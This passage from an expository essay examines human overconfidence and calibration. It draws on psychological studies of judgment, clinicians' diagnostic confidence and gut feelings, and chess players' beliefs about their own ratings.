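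In a 1965 study that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp measured confidence. He had 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, read about a real patient in four stages. After each stage, they answered the same 25 questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes and said how likely their answers were to be right. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

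| Latest material read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the man | 26% | 33% |
| His childhood | 23% | 39% |
| His years at school and college | 28% | 46% |
| His army service and later life | 28% | 53% |

The judges began only slightly overconfident. By the end they knew much more about the patient, and their confidence had risen by 20 percentage points, but their accuracy had risen by only about two. Each new chapter presumably gave them a fuller picture of him but did little to help them answer the questions. The study covered only one patient, and the judges never did much better than guessing. In a more regular environment, extra information might have raised their accuracy as well as their confidence.

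People can also make evidence look more coherent than it is. Griffin, in *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence*, describes 35 tests by Marks and Kammann of "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see a distant place by psychic means. Viewers described places they could not see, and judges tried to match the descriptions to the places. Both were confident of their matches, but the results were never statistically significant. When Marks and Kammann went with a viewer to the places, they saw him notice whatever fitted his description and ignore the rest.

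### Strength and weight of evidence

Coherence alone doesn't easily explain why people are sometimes less confident than they should be. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) summarises an explanation proposed by Tversky and Dale Griffin. They distinguish the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, from its weight, which is how much trust it deserves. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warm the letter is and the weight is how credible the writer is. People respond mostly to strength and make too little allowance for weight.

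A coin makes it possible to calculate the right answer. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by 3 to 2, and both are equally likely beforehand. Every head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5, so

odds of a heads bias = 1.5^(heads − tails)

If a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails, three heads in three tosses give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, that the coin favors heads. That is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in 17 tosses give the same probability, because there are again three more heads than tails. But three out of three looks far more convincing. In an experiment Griffin and Tversky published in 1992, the typical participant was about 85% confident after three heads in three tosses, which was too high, and about 60% confident after ten in 17, which was too low.

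According to Tversky, people pay more attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how striking it is, than to its weight, which depends on things like sample size. He used this to explain two sets of findings that seemed to disagree. In experiments by the psychologist Ward Edwards, people who saw large samples of fairly weak evidence changed their minds too little. Tversky and Kahneman had found that researchers trusted striking results from small samples too much.

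Griffin and Tversky also had people predict their own choices and those of someone they had just met in a series of games where each player could cooperate or compete. People were overconfident in their predictions about the other person and slightly underconfident in those about themselves. Tversky's explanation is that a brief meeting can leave a strong impression based on very little evidence, while people have a great deal of evidence about themselves, but it is mixed.

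He admits that real-life evidence often cannot be readily divided into strength and weight. A nurse's impression of an infant, for example, has no sample size. If a researcher decides that evidence had little weight only after the judge turns out to be overconfident, the theory doesn't explain the overconfidence. It needs a separate measure of weight, such as how often similar impressions have proved right.

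### Confidence as learned cue validity

In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting offered a more favourable account, in which confidence reflects what people have learned about the world. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger and doesn't know either population. She remembers that only one has a team in the top football league, and she has learned that such cities are usually larger. If the city with the team is larger in 90% of such pairs, she chooses it and says she is 90% sure.

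She will be well calibrated as long as the questions are a fair sample of all such pairs. But people who write quizzes tend to prefer questions with surprising answers. Suppose there are 100 pairs in which only one city has a team, and the cue is wrong for ten of them. A researcher who uses those ten and ten pairs for which the cue is right will find that she is 90% confident but only 50% correct. Her confidence accurately reflects what she has learned, and the overconfidence comes from the researcher's choice of questions.

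To test this, Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew 25 large West German cities at random and asked participants to compare every possible pair, which made 300 questions. The same people answered 50 general knowledge questions of the kind used in earlier research:

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled cities | 71% | 72% |
| Selected general knowledge | 67% | 53% |

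Overconfidence disappeared with the random sample. After each set of 50 questions, participants also estimated how many they had got right. Even for the general knowledge questions, these estimates were not too high on average. The same people could therefore be overconfident about single answers and realistic about the total. Gigerenzer and his colleagues explained that people estimate a total from their experience of similar tests, but base their confidence in a single answer on the cue they used.

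### The dispute over sampling and difficulty

The two sets of questions differed in difficulty as well as in how the researchers chose them. Participants got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the others, and people tend to be more overconfident when questions are hard. Griffin and Tversky therefore chose pairs of American states at random and asked which state had more people, a higher voter turnout or a larger share of high school graduates. Participants were overconfident on all three. On education, they were right about half the time, but their confidence was about two thirds. Griffin and Tversky suggested that people have vivid impressions of a state's education, for instance from its famous universities, but that these impressions are a poor guide to how many residents finish school.

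This result challenges the idea that random sampling is enough to make people calibrated. Defenders can reasonably reply that people rarely learn about graduation rates, so they have had no chance to learn how valid their cues are. But this reply narrows the theory to subjects in which people have had useful experience.

*Confidence in judgment* (Harvey, 1997), a review of the debate, concludes that some overconfidence remains after researchers correct the sampling. A review by Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) was more favourable to Gigerenzer's side. They compared 130 sets of results and found almost no overconfidence, on average, in those with representative questions. Both reviews are consistent with the view that quiz questions had exaggerated the problem, and they disagree mainly about how much overconfidence is left.

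Harvey also describes the argument that overconfidence may be partly a statistical artefact caused by regression to the mean. Suppose people are 75% confident in every answer, and get 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right. If there are equal numbers of both, they are calibrated overall, but look overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. When researchers classify questions by how many people got them right, some of the "hard" ones may be questions on which people had bad luck. But if the difference in difficulty is real, these people have failed to notice it, so they lack self-knowledge even though their average confidence is right.

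Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, found the same pattern in visual comparisons. People were underconfident when the comparison was easy and overconfident when it was hard. Trick questions are a less likely explanation here, because an experimenter can make such a task harder by making the two things more alike. People's confidence also became a poorer guide to which of their answers were right as the task became harder. This is discouraging for experts, who most need a warning when a case is difficult.

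### Agreement among considerations

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, began by studying the reasons people give for their answers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had participants list reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one. Their confidence then matched their accuracy better than usual. In a second experiment, participants chose first and then gave a reason for their choice, a reason against it, or both. Having to think of a reason against their choice improved the match, but giving only a supporting reason did not, presumably because they had already thought of reasons in favour.

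Koriat later developed this work into his self-consistency model, which he set out fully in 2012. When people face a question, several considerations come to mind, such as facts, associations and hunches. They choose the answer that most of these support, and their confidence depends on how strongly the considerations agree. People with similar experience draw on largely the same considerations.

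As a simplified example, suppose three considerations come to mind at random from a large stock, and the person follows the majority. She feels sure if all three agree and less sure if they split two to one.

| | Most considerations are right (80%) | Most considerations are wrong (only 30% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three agree | 52% | 37% |
| Correct when all three agree | 98% | 7% |
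| Correct when they split two to one | 80% | 30% |

A person's greater confidence goes with greater accuracy when most of the considerations she can draw on point to the right answer. When most of them point to the wrong answer, she is most likely to be wrong when she feels sure. She follows the same procedure and has the same feeling in both cases. For example, someone trying to remember whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia may think of many things that make Sydney seem important but are irrelevant to the question.

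Koriat's experiments support this reversal. People were more confident when they gave the answer that most others gave, whether or not it was right. On questions that most people got wrong, they were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. In a 2012 study, he took the more confident person's answer to each question from pairs of people. This usually improved accuracy, but reduced it on questions that most people got wrong.

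These findings explain how ordinary confidence can be useful most of the time without direct access to the truth. They don't show whether experts' considerations are mostly right in a given profession. Kahneman and Klein maintain that judging this requires knowing about the environment and the feedback the expert gets.

### What this implies for experts in regular environments

On the cue validity account, a neonatal nurse should become well calibrated if she has valid cues and promptly learns which infants had an infection, including those she thought were well. After enough cases, she learns how often each sign precedes an infection, so when she feels 80% sure, she is right about 80% of the time. She could still become overconfident if she moved to a hospital with unusually difficult cases. The familiar signs would be wrong more often there, and her confidence would adjust only as she saw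 the results.

On the coherence account, her confidence can be useful for a different reason. In a regular environment, signs often occur together because they have the same cause, and conflicting signs may mean that something unusual is happening. Coherence would then be a valid cue, and she would tend to be surer when she was right. But she would be too sure whenever several signs had a common source that misled her. If a faulty incubator has made an infant cold, pale and sluggish, for example, the three signs together may look like strong evidence of infection. On the strength and weight account, a single dramatic sign would also make her too confident, while many small signs would not make her confident enough.

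On Koriat's account, a nurse's experience supplies mostly sound considerations, so her confidence should usually track her accuracy. It would fail to do so when ordinary professional knowledge suggests the wrong answer. Some signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who had only treated adults might be confidently wrong about an infant. A colleague from the same ward could not easily correct her, because the colleague would draw on the same experience and probably agree.

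Confidence can therefore be trustworthy in a regular environment under all the accounts, but only under the cue validity account is calibration the normal result of learning there. Adding a redundant sign to some of the nurse's cases would be a good test. She should become surer if her confidence comes from coherence, but her confidence should hardly change if she has learned how valid the signs are in combination.

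Kahneman and Tversky's studies of correlated scores support the view that confidence comes from coherence, but they do not show that the effect would persist after years of feedback. In the prediction experiments of their 1972 paper, participants made only a few judgements and were not told the outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky point out that in experiments with many trials and feedback, people's predictions come to reflect the spread of the actual results. Gigerenzer's participants had presumably learned about German cities in everyday life, and they were not experts. Neither side had tested people who met, in their own profession, the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set out in 2009.

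### Anomalies outside and errors inside

Kahneman and Klein believe that experts can't spot their own faulty intuitions. The recognition model suggests why this might be so, even if experts can spot an abnormal situation. The captain who ordered his men out of the hot, quiet room could compare it with many ordinary fires. To notice a faulty intuition, he would need a similar sense of how faulty intuitions differ from sound ones. But he doesn't know where either came from, so he has little to compare.

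Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle that shows how an error can pass unnoticed. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at elite American universities gave the wrong answer, as did as many as 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Checking the answer takes a few seconds, but nothing about the puzzle looks strange enough to make people check.

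People can also fail to recognise an influence on their judgement even when someone points it out. If a researcher first asks whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people give a much higher estimate than if the researcher mentions $30,000. Kahneman and Klein expect the two groups to differ by about $35,000. The $100,000 figure brings expensive models to mind, and people base their estimate on those models. They tend to be quite confident in the estimate and confidently deny that the first question affected it.

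Griffin compares such judgements with perception, which also feels like a direct view of the world. In one optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. We can trust a ruler over our eyes, but it's less clear what we could use to check a judgement. Checking also takes mental effort, and Kahneman and Klein note that other demanding tasks interfere with it. A commander at a dangerous fire would therefore find it hard to examine his own thinking.

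The contrast between anomalies and faulty intuitions is less sharp than it may sound. An expert who notices something odd will probably feel less sure, and experts are more likely to be wrong in odd cases, so noticing anomalies should make confidence track accuracy to some extent. Suppose a commander attends 90 ordinary fires, where he is right 90% of the time, and ten strange ones, where he is right 40% of the time. He notices something odd in five of the strange fires and is sure of himself in the other 95 fires.

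| | Fires | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, feels sure | 90 | 9 |
| Strange but unnoticed, feels sure | 5 | 3 |
| Strange and noticed, feels unsure | 5 | 3 |

His doubts are well founded, because he is wrong in three of the five fires where he has them. But he feels sure when he makes 12 of his 15 mistakes. Even if he noticed every strange fire, he would still feel sure when he made the nine mistakes at fires that look normal. So someone can be very good at recognising anomalies and still have no warning of most of their errors.

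The claim about anomalies relies largely on interviews with experienced firefighters and descriptions of physicians, while the claim about faulty intuitions relies largely on laboratory tasks in which the participants had no special skill. A fair comparison of the two abilities would need an experiment that records experts' confidence in both ordinary and unusual cases. Kahneman and Klein say only that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is "not consistently high", so confidence could still be a useful guide to accuracy in some professions.

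They also give a simpler reason not to rely on confidence. They repeat the saying that true experts know when they don't know, and add that non-experts certainly do not. Even if the saying is right, a listener would first have to find out whether the speaker is a true expert, and can't tell that from how confident the speaker sounds.

### The premortem

People who cannot feel which of their judgements are wrong can still look for reasons they might be wrong. Klein devised the premortem for teams that are about to adopt a plan. After going over the plan, the members imagine that it has ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down all the reasons for the failure. A facilitator then collects the reasons from each member in turn, starting with the leader.

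A premortem treats the plan's failure as a fact because, according to research that Kahneman and Klein cite, people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. It also makes criticism easier to voice. People tend to keep their doubts to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan, but Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that in a premortem they show how clever they are by finding problems. Experiments by Koriat and colleagues provide some independent support, because participants' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had to think of reasons against their own answers.

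Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They had 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and rate their confidence in it. Confidence fell more among those who did a premortem than among those who criticised the plan in the ordinary way or listed its pros and cons.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. A team with an excellent plan can also think of reasons it might fail, and may become less sure of a plan it should trust. To show that premortems improve calibration, researchers would have to follow many plans and compare the teams' confidence with the results. To show that premortems improve sensitivity, they would have to find that confidence falls further for the plans that later fail. The flu experiment couldn't show either, because nobody carried out the plan.

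Kahneman guessed that a premortem would seldom cause a team to abandon a plan, but would lead to changes that everyone recognised as improvements. That would make it worthwhile even if it did little for calibration. But a premortem can only reveal problems that somebody in the room can imagine, and it takes time that many experts do not have. The lieutenant on the highway overpass had less than a minute to imagine how his rescue might go wrong, and it did not occur to him that the belt was too large.

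## Clinicians: well-founded confidence in some tasks and not in others

Nurses and physicians make many kinds of judgement, and the conditions for skilled intuition may hold for some of them but not for others. Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors among both the good performers and the poor ones. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of skill in some tasks and none in others *fractionated expertise*, and believe it is the rule among professionals. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much less good at spotting signs of fraud. Chess is one of the few exceptions, because a master will not meet a genuinely new challenge.

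Klein and Kahneman had different examples in mind. Klein thought of experts who perform a single task, such as diagnosis, and occasionally meet a case unlike any they have seen. Kahneman thought of professionals who use their knowledge to answer a different question, such as a financial analyst who knows a company well and then judges its shares.

The concept can explain any failure after the fact, because someone can always say that the expert was working outside the part of the job she was good at. To predict anything with it, researchers have to divide the job into tasks beforehand, according to the cues each task offers and the feedback experts get on its outcomes.

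### Why the boundary is hard to see

A clinician, like the intelligence analyst who did well with troop movements, can carry her confidence over from judgements she can check to ones she can't. Suppose she makes 90 short-term judgements, gets 80% of them right and learns how every one turned out. She also makes ten long-term predictions, gets half of them right and learns the outcome of only two, one of which she got right. She knows of 73 correct judgements out of 92, or 79%. If she bases her confidence on this combined record, she will be well calibrated on short-term judgements but almost 30 percentage points too confident on long-term ones. Keeping separate records would help only if she found out what happened to more of the long-term patients.

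Clinical tasks differ a great deal in how soon and how clearly the outcome returns:

| Judgement | When the outcome can return | What the clinician may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient with a cough has pneumonia | The same day, from an X-ray | Whether patients she did not X-ray had it |
| Whether a child at a general practice has a serious infection | Within days | Whether a child she sent home later went to hospital |
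| What is wrong with an ambulance patient | After the hospital's tests | The hospital's diagnosis, unless someone passes it on |
| How well a patient will recover from a cardiac arrest | After weeks or months | How a patient would have done if doctors had not stopped treatment |

*Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which clinicians wrongly predicted survival and functional outcome after cardiac arrest in a third of their assessments. The review counts this as evidence of overconfidence, but judging overconfidence also requires a record of how sure the clinicians were.

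Ambulance staff know that they lack feedback on their patients' diagnoses. In a 2025 German survey, *The urgent need for patients’ diagnoses and outcome feedback*, about 400 of them said that learning the hospital's final diagnosis would help in their daily work. Of these, 95% wanted it to learn for future calls, and 79% wanted it as soon as possible. Some 82% hoped to become more confident in their own assessments, although accurate feedback would make some of them less confident. *FPHC Wellbeing Charter*, a 2025 document for prehospital clinicians, lists the main barriers to feedback as a lack of resources and perceived problems with the rules on sharing information.

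### Pneumonia: useful estimates that are too high

Pneumonia should be a favourable case, since an X-ray can quickly show whether a patient has it. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009), a reprint of an older study, examined physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they took account of how much more predictive some symptoms were than others and appeared to use the base rate correctly. Their estimates were therefore poorly calibrated but could still help to show which patients were at greater risk.

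The overestimates do not fit well with the view that prompt, clear feedback produces calibration, and selective feedback does not easily explain them. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia more probable. This selective feedback should lower high estimates, because physicians would often learn that their suspicions were wrong but seldom learn about the cases they had missed.

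Perhaps the physicians named higher probabilities partly out of caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Most physicians in Christensen-Szalanski's research also seemed to have a threshold above which they acted as though the patient had the disease. If a physician with a threshold of 30% orders an X-ray and it is clear, she has made no mistake by her own standard, so she may see nothing to correct. The thresholds varied widely among physicians, so two of them could agree on a patient's risk and still treat him differently.

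Physicians may also give too little weight to evidence against the disease. In *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead reported that physicians misused informative normal findings in patients with acute cough, possibly because people have trouble processing the absence of a problem. Underweighting these findings would lead a doctor to overestimate the risk of pneumonia. That result is hard to reconcile with their other study, in which physicians did respond to whether symptoms were present or absent.

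### Easier and harder cases

In 2013 Meyer and colleagues published an experiment with 118 general internists in the United States. Each diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. The cases unfolded in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general tests and a definitive test. After each stage the physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence. Before seeing the definitive test, they said what further help they would want.

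| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Physicians' accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points on harder cases, while their confidence fell by less than one point out of ten. They asked for more reference materials for these cases but, according to CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, generally did not seek more tests or consultations. The more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested.

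Meyer and Singh (2016) explain that this is dangerous because physicians rely on their assessment of their own thinking when they decide whether to look for more information or help. According to *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, too much confidence may lead a doctor to stop considering alternatives too soon, while too little may lead to unnecessary tests. A doctor who is sure also orders fewer tests, so she has fewer chances to learn that she was wrong.

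The experiment has the same weakness as the quiz questions in earlier research on overconfidence, because the researchers chose two of the four cases for their difficulty. Only about one diagnosis in seventeen was right in those cases, so the familiar cues probably pointed away from the correct diagnosis. Patients like these may be rare. A confidence of 7.2 out of ten is also not quite the same as a stated probability of 72%. But however one reads the scale, the physicians were almost as confident when they were nearly always wrong as when they were right more than half the time.

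### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies find a somewhat closer link between confidence and accuracy. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025) comes closest to the earlier result. Participants assessed seven cases. Between the easiest case and the hardest, the share who were right fell from 69.8% to 34.9%, but average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of ten.

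In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), doctors and medical students were more accurate and more confident when identifying acute ear infections than when identifying normal eardrums or fluid behind the eardrum. The most experienced group was the most accurate and the most confident.

In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), clinicians assessed images of facial skin lesions, some of which were melanomas. The study had three settings, with a different range of possible diagnoses in each:

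| Range of diagnoses | Correct, all answers | Correct, confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Widest | 48.7% | 52.8% |
| Narrower | 60.0% | 66.4% |
| Melanoma or benign | 71.2% | 78.1% |

A confident answer was only four to seven percentage points more likely to be right than an average one, though the study describes the link between confidence and accuracy as strong. The gap was smallest where accuracy was lowest. Experience hardly helped in the widest setting, where clinicians with less than a year of practice were right 47.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for those with more than eight years.

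Sometimes a person's confidence is a much better guide to their overall accuracy than to whether a particular diagnosis is right. In *Periodontal precision* (2025), dentists and students who were more confident on average were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.36. But confidence varied little from case to case, so it could not have helped much to identify the wrong diagnoses.

The best result comes from a test of knowledge about brain death, which is easier to mark than a diagnosis. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026), anaesthesiology residents got 80.9% of the questions right but were confident in only 64.2% of their answers. Their confident answers were right 90.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the rest. The study describes the residents as underconfident by 16.7 points. That seems harsh, because a doctor is right not to feel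 confident in an answer that has a 63% chance of being correct. Still, about half of the residents got at least one confident answer wrong.

### A gut feeling about a sick child

General practitioners see many children with minor infections and very few with dangerous ones. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analyses a study of 3,890 such children, in which doctors in Flanders took part in 2004. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the history and examination. Doctors also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. The researchers later found out which children had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection.

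Three measures describe how good the feeling was:

- *Diagnostic sensitivity* is the share of seriously ill children about whom the doctor had the feeling. It is unrelated to the sensitivity of confidence discussed earlier.
- *Specificity* is the share of the other children about whom he did not have it.
- The *likelihood ratio* is the number by which the feeling multiplies the odds of serious illness. It equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity).

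| | All children | Children who did not seem seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 3,890 | 3,369 |
| Serious infections | 21 | 6 |
| Serious infections with gut feeling | 13 | 2 |
| False alarms | 107 | 44 |
| Diagnostic sensitivity | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 22.4 | 25.5 |

The right-hand column is more interesting for self-knowledge, because these doctors' feeling contradicted their own reassuring assessment. Before taking the feeling into account, the odds of serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. Multiplying by 25.5 gives 1 to 22, a probability of a little over 4%. Of the 46 alarms, 44 were false, but most parents would want a doctor to act on a risk of that size.

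So the doctors' doubts helped identify where their assessments had gone wrong, but they had doubts about only two of the six mistakes. Because so few children were seriously ill, the numbers are also very imprecise, and the likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 8 and 82.

Doctors could see or hear most of what set off the feeling. They were more likely to have it if the child was drowsy, did not laugh or breathed abnormally, and much more likely if the parents thought the illness was unlike any the child had had before. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that experts detect anomalies in the situation and not in their own thinking.

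Doctors did not always act on the feeling. Nine of the 21 seriously ill children were not referred to hospital at first, and in four of those cases the doctor had felt that something was wrong. One doctor thought a drowsy, inconsolable child was having an asthma attack, but the child turned out to have pneumonia.

The feeling was no more accurate in more senior doctors, but they reported it less often. Van den Bruel and colleagues presume that these doctors had absorbed its triggers into their ordinary assessment. Poor opportunities to learn may also explain why accuracy did not improve with experience. Only about one child in 185 had a serious infection, and Van den Bruel points out in the University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored* that doctors have less experience of such infections than they used to because of immunisation.

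### A larger study with a weaker result

In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (2018), Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues studied 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at general practices in England. Clinicians had a gut feeling about 1,706 of them, of whom 30 (1.8%) went into hospital within 30 days. Of the 6,671 other children with a recorded answer, 48 (0.7%) did. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with 22 in Flanders.

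Once the researchers allowed for signs such as wheezing, the feeling no longer predicted admission. This is a demanding test, because the feeling passes only if it adds something to what the clinician has already written down. A feeling that came entirely from valid signs would fail the test even if it was right. But the result does undermine the idea that these clinicians sensed something beyond the recorded signs.

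The two studies probably measured different things. English clinicians reported the feeling for 20% of children, and Turnbull and colleagues think many clinicians took the term to mean any significant illness. When the researchers counted only children whose illness had seemed mild, as in Flanders, they again found no link with admission, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong link.

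Treatment may have hidden some correct judgements. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had the feeling about and 26% of the others. If the drugs kept some children out of hospital, a well-founded worry would look like a false alarm. The waiter's case is the opposite, because his good service earns him the tips he predicted. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that antibiotics hid many correct judgements, since there is little evidence that they prevent admissions for these infections.

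In Flanders, the bias could have been in the opposite direction, because doctors referred children more often when they had the feeling, and further tests at the hospital may have led to some of the admissions that counted as correct predictions.

Seniority did make a difference among hospital doctors assessing children with fever. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports that a gut feeling of serious illness had limited value, especially when it came from residents. Feeling reassured did predict that a child had no serious bacterial infection. Hospital doctors often see test results within hours, so they may learn more from experience than general practitioners do, but senior doctors also differ from residents in many other ways.

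A doctor can also combine the gut feeling with other signs. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that largely excludes serious infection if the doctor has no gut feeling and the child has no breathlessness, no temperature above 39.5°C and, if aged 12 to 30 months, no diarrhoea. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%.

### Nurses' worry

Interviews with neonatal nurses did not show how often the nurses' worries were right. Hospitals have nonetheless made worry an official reason to call for help. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that early warning systems often include worry for patients whose other signs do not indicate deterioration, although what it means to worry is not always clear.

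*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that nurses often described worrying before a patient's vital signs changed. Almost all of this evidence was retrospective, so nurses who knew that a patient had collapsed may have remembered more worry than they felt at the time.

In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem. Nurses on four adult wards rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again whenever it increased. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, 169 patients had a condition or transfer that counted as an outcome event, and the nurses' worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. A graded rating made in advance is close to a statement of confidence, so such data could also show whether patients deteriorate more often at each higher level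 of worry.

With about one event in 184 shifts, even an excellent nurse would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose nurses worried about 90% of the patients who were going to deteriorate and only 10% of the others. They would raise about 152 correct alarms and 3,100 false ones. A nurse who saw that her worries were usually false alarms might start to ignore them. The feedback would be even more misleading if she called a doctor who prevented the deterioration.

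Some of this worry comes from listening to patients. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical wards, found that when nurses worried about patients who developed complications, a common reason was that the patients said they felt worse. The parents in Flanders gave doctors a similar cue.

### Feedback or difficulty

Poor feedback would explain why clinicians are overconfident in some tasks, but so would the difficulty of those tasks. People are also overconfident in hard visual comparisons, where professional feedback plays no part. Meyer and colleagues varied the difficulty of their cases but not what the physicians had learned from earlier patients, so either explanation fits their results.

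The two usually occur together in practice. A rare disease is hard to recognise, and a doctor who misses it may never hear of the correct diagnosis because a specialist makes it months later. To separate them, researchers could find two tasks that the same clinicians perform equally well, but with prompt outcomes in only one. Suppose accuracy is 70% in both:

| | Confidence if feedback corrects it | Confidence if only difficulty matters |
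|---|---|---|
| Task with prompt outcomes | 70% | 80% |
| Task without outcomes | 80% | 80% |

Finding such tasks would be difficult, and they might differ in other ways. An experiment could instead randomly choose which clinicians learn the right answer after each practice case, then test everyone on new cases without giving answers. The researchers would have to report accuracy and confidence separately. If feedback raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and confidence stays at 75%, calibration improves by ten points even though the clinicians have not learned to doubt themselves. Using both easy and hard cases in the test would show whether feedback makes clinicians' confidence respond more to difficulty.

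The kind of feedback clinicians receive also matters. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025) warns that supervisors who know a case ended badly may judge the doctor's reasoning more harshly, and that people do not always accept or use negative evaluations. A laboratory result or the hospital's final diagnosis is harder to dismiss as someone's opinion.

Researchers could test this outside the laboratory with ambulance services. If hospitals cannot start sending diagnoses back to all crews at once, they could choose at random which crews receive them first. Every crew would record its suspected diagnosis and its confidence before handing over the patient, for consecutive calls and not just memorable ones. The researchers would then compare crews with and without feedback on the same kinds of call, so that differences in difficulty are not mistaken for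 an effect of feedback.

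## Chess players: what years of exact feedback teach about one's own ability

Tournament chess players learn the result at the end of every game, whereas ambulance crews seldom hear whether they were right. Everything relevant is on the board, the same patterns recur for decades, and nobody can dispute the result. Chess meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions about as well as any human activity can. Players also have a published rating of their strength, which few other experts have. If good feedback is enough to teach people their own ability, chess players should know theirs.

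### How a rating works

The number is the Elo rating, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. The difference *d* between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points that the first player should score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, so E is not quite the probability of winning.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Expected points in ten games |
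|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 89 | 62.5% | 6.25 |
| 100 | 64% | 6.4 |
| 200 | 76% | 7.6 |
| 400 | 91% | 9.1 |

After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant chosen by the chess organisation. If K is 20, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 10 points, and one who beats an opponent rated 400 points higher gains about 18. Someone whose rating is too low will score better than expected and gain points until the rating matches their strength.

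A rating is still an estimate. *Quantifying human performance in chess* describes a newer system, Glicko, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is and increases that uncertainty when the player has been inactive.

### What players believe about their own strength

More than 25 years ago, the psychologist Christopher Chabris surveyed 159 players at chess tournaments about their ratings. The players seemed overconfident, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, but he and his colleagues wanted a much larger sample and put the project aside until 2018. They published the results in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025).

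The researchers ran a survey and a replication, and preregistered both, meaning they committed to their methods in advance. The combined sample was 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, aged 5 to 88, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. Young (2025) adds that the researchers recruited them with help from the US Chess Federation, a chess magazine and a training app, and that one player was a grandmaster then ranked 20th in the world.

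The players stated their official rating and then the rating they thought reflected their true current ability. They also predicted the results of ten-game matches against imaginary opponents with various ratings. On average, they knew their official ratings but put their true ability 89 points higher. This is overconfidence in the sense that they rated themselves above their measured ability.

About 29% thought their rating was accurate and 14% thought it was too high, which leaves about 57% who thought it was too low. Since only this last group raised the average, its members must have claimed an average of at least 155 extra points. Similarly, the chess writer Jeremy Silman, quoted in a reader's comment on *Calibration in chess* (2011), recalled that players had always told him they were really stronger than their rating, usually by 200 points.

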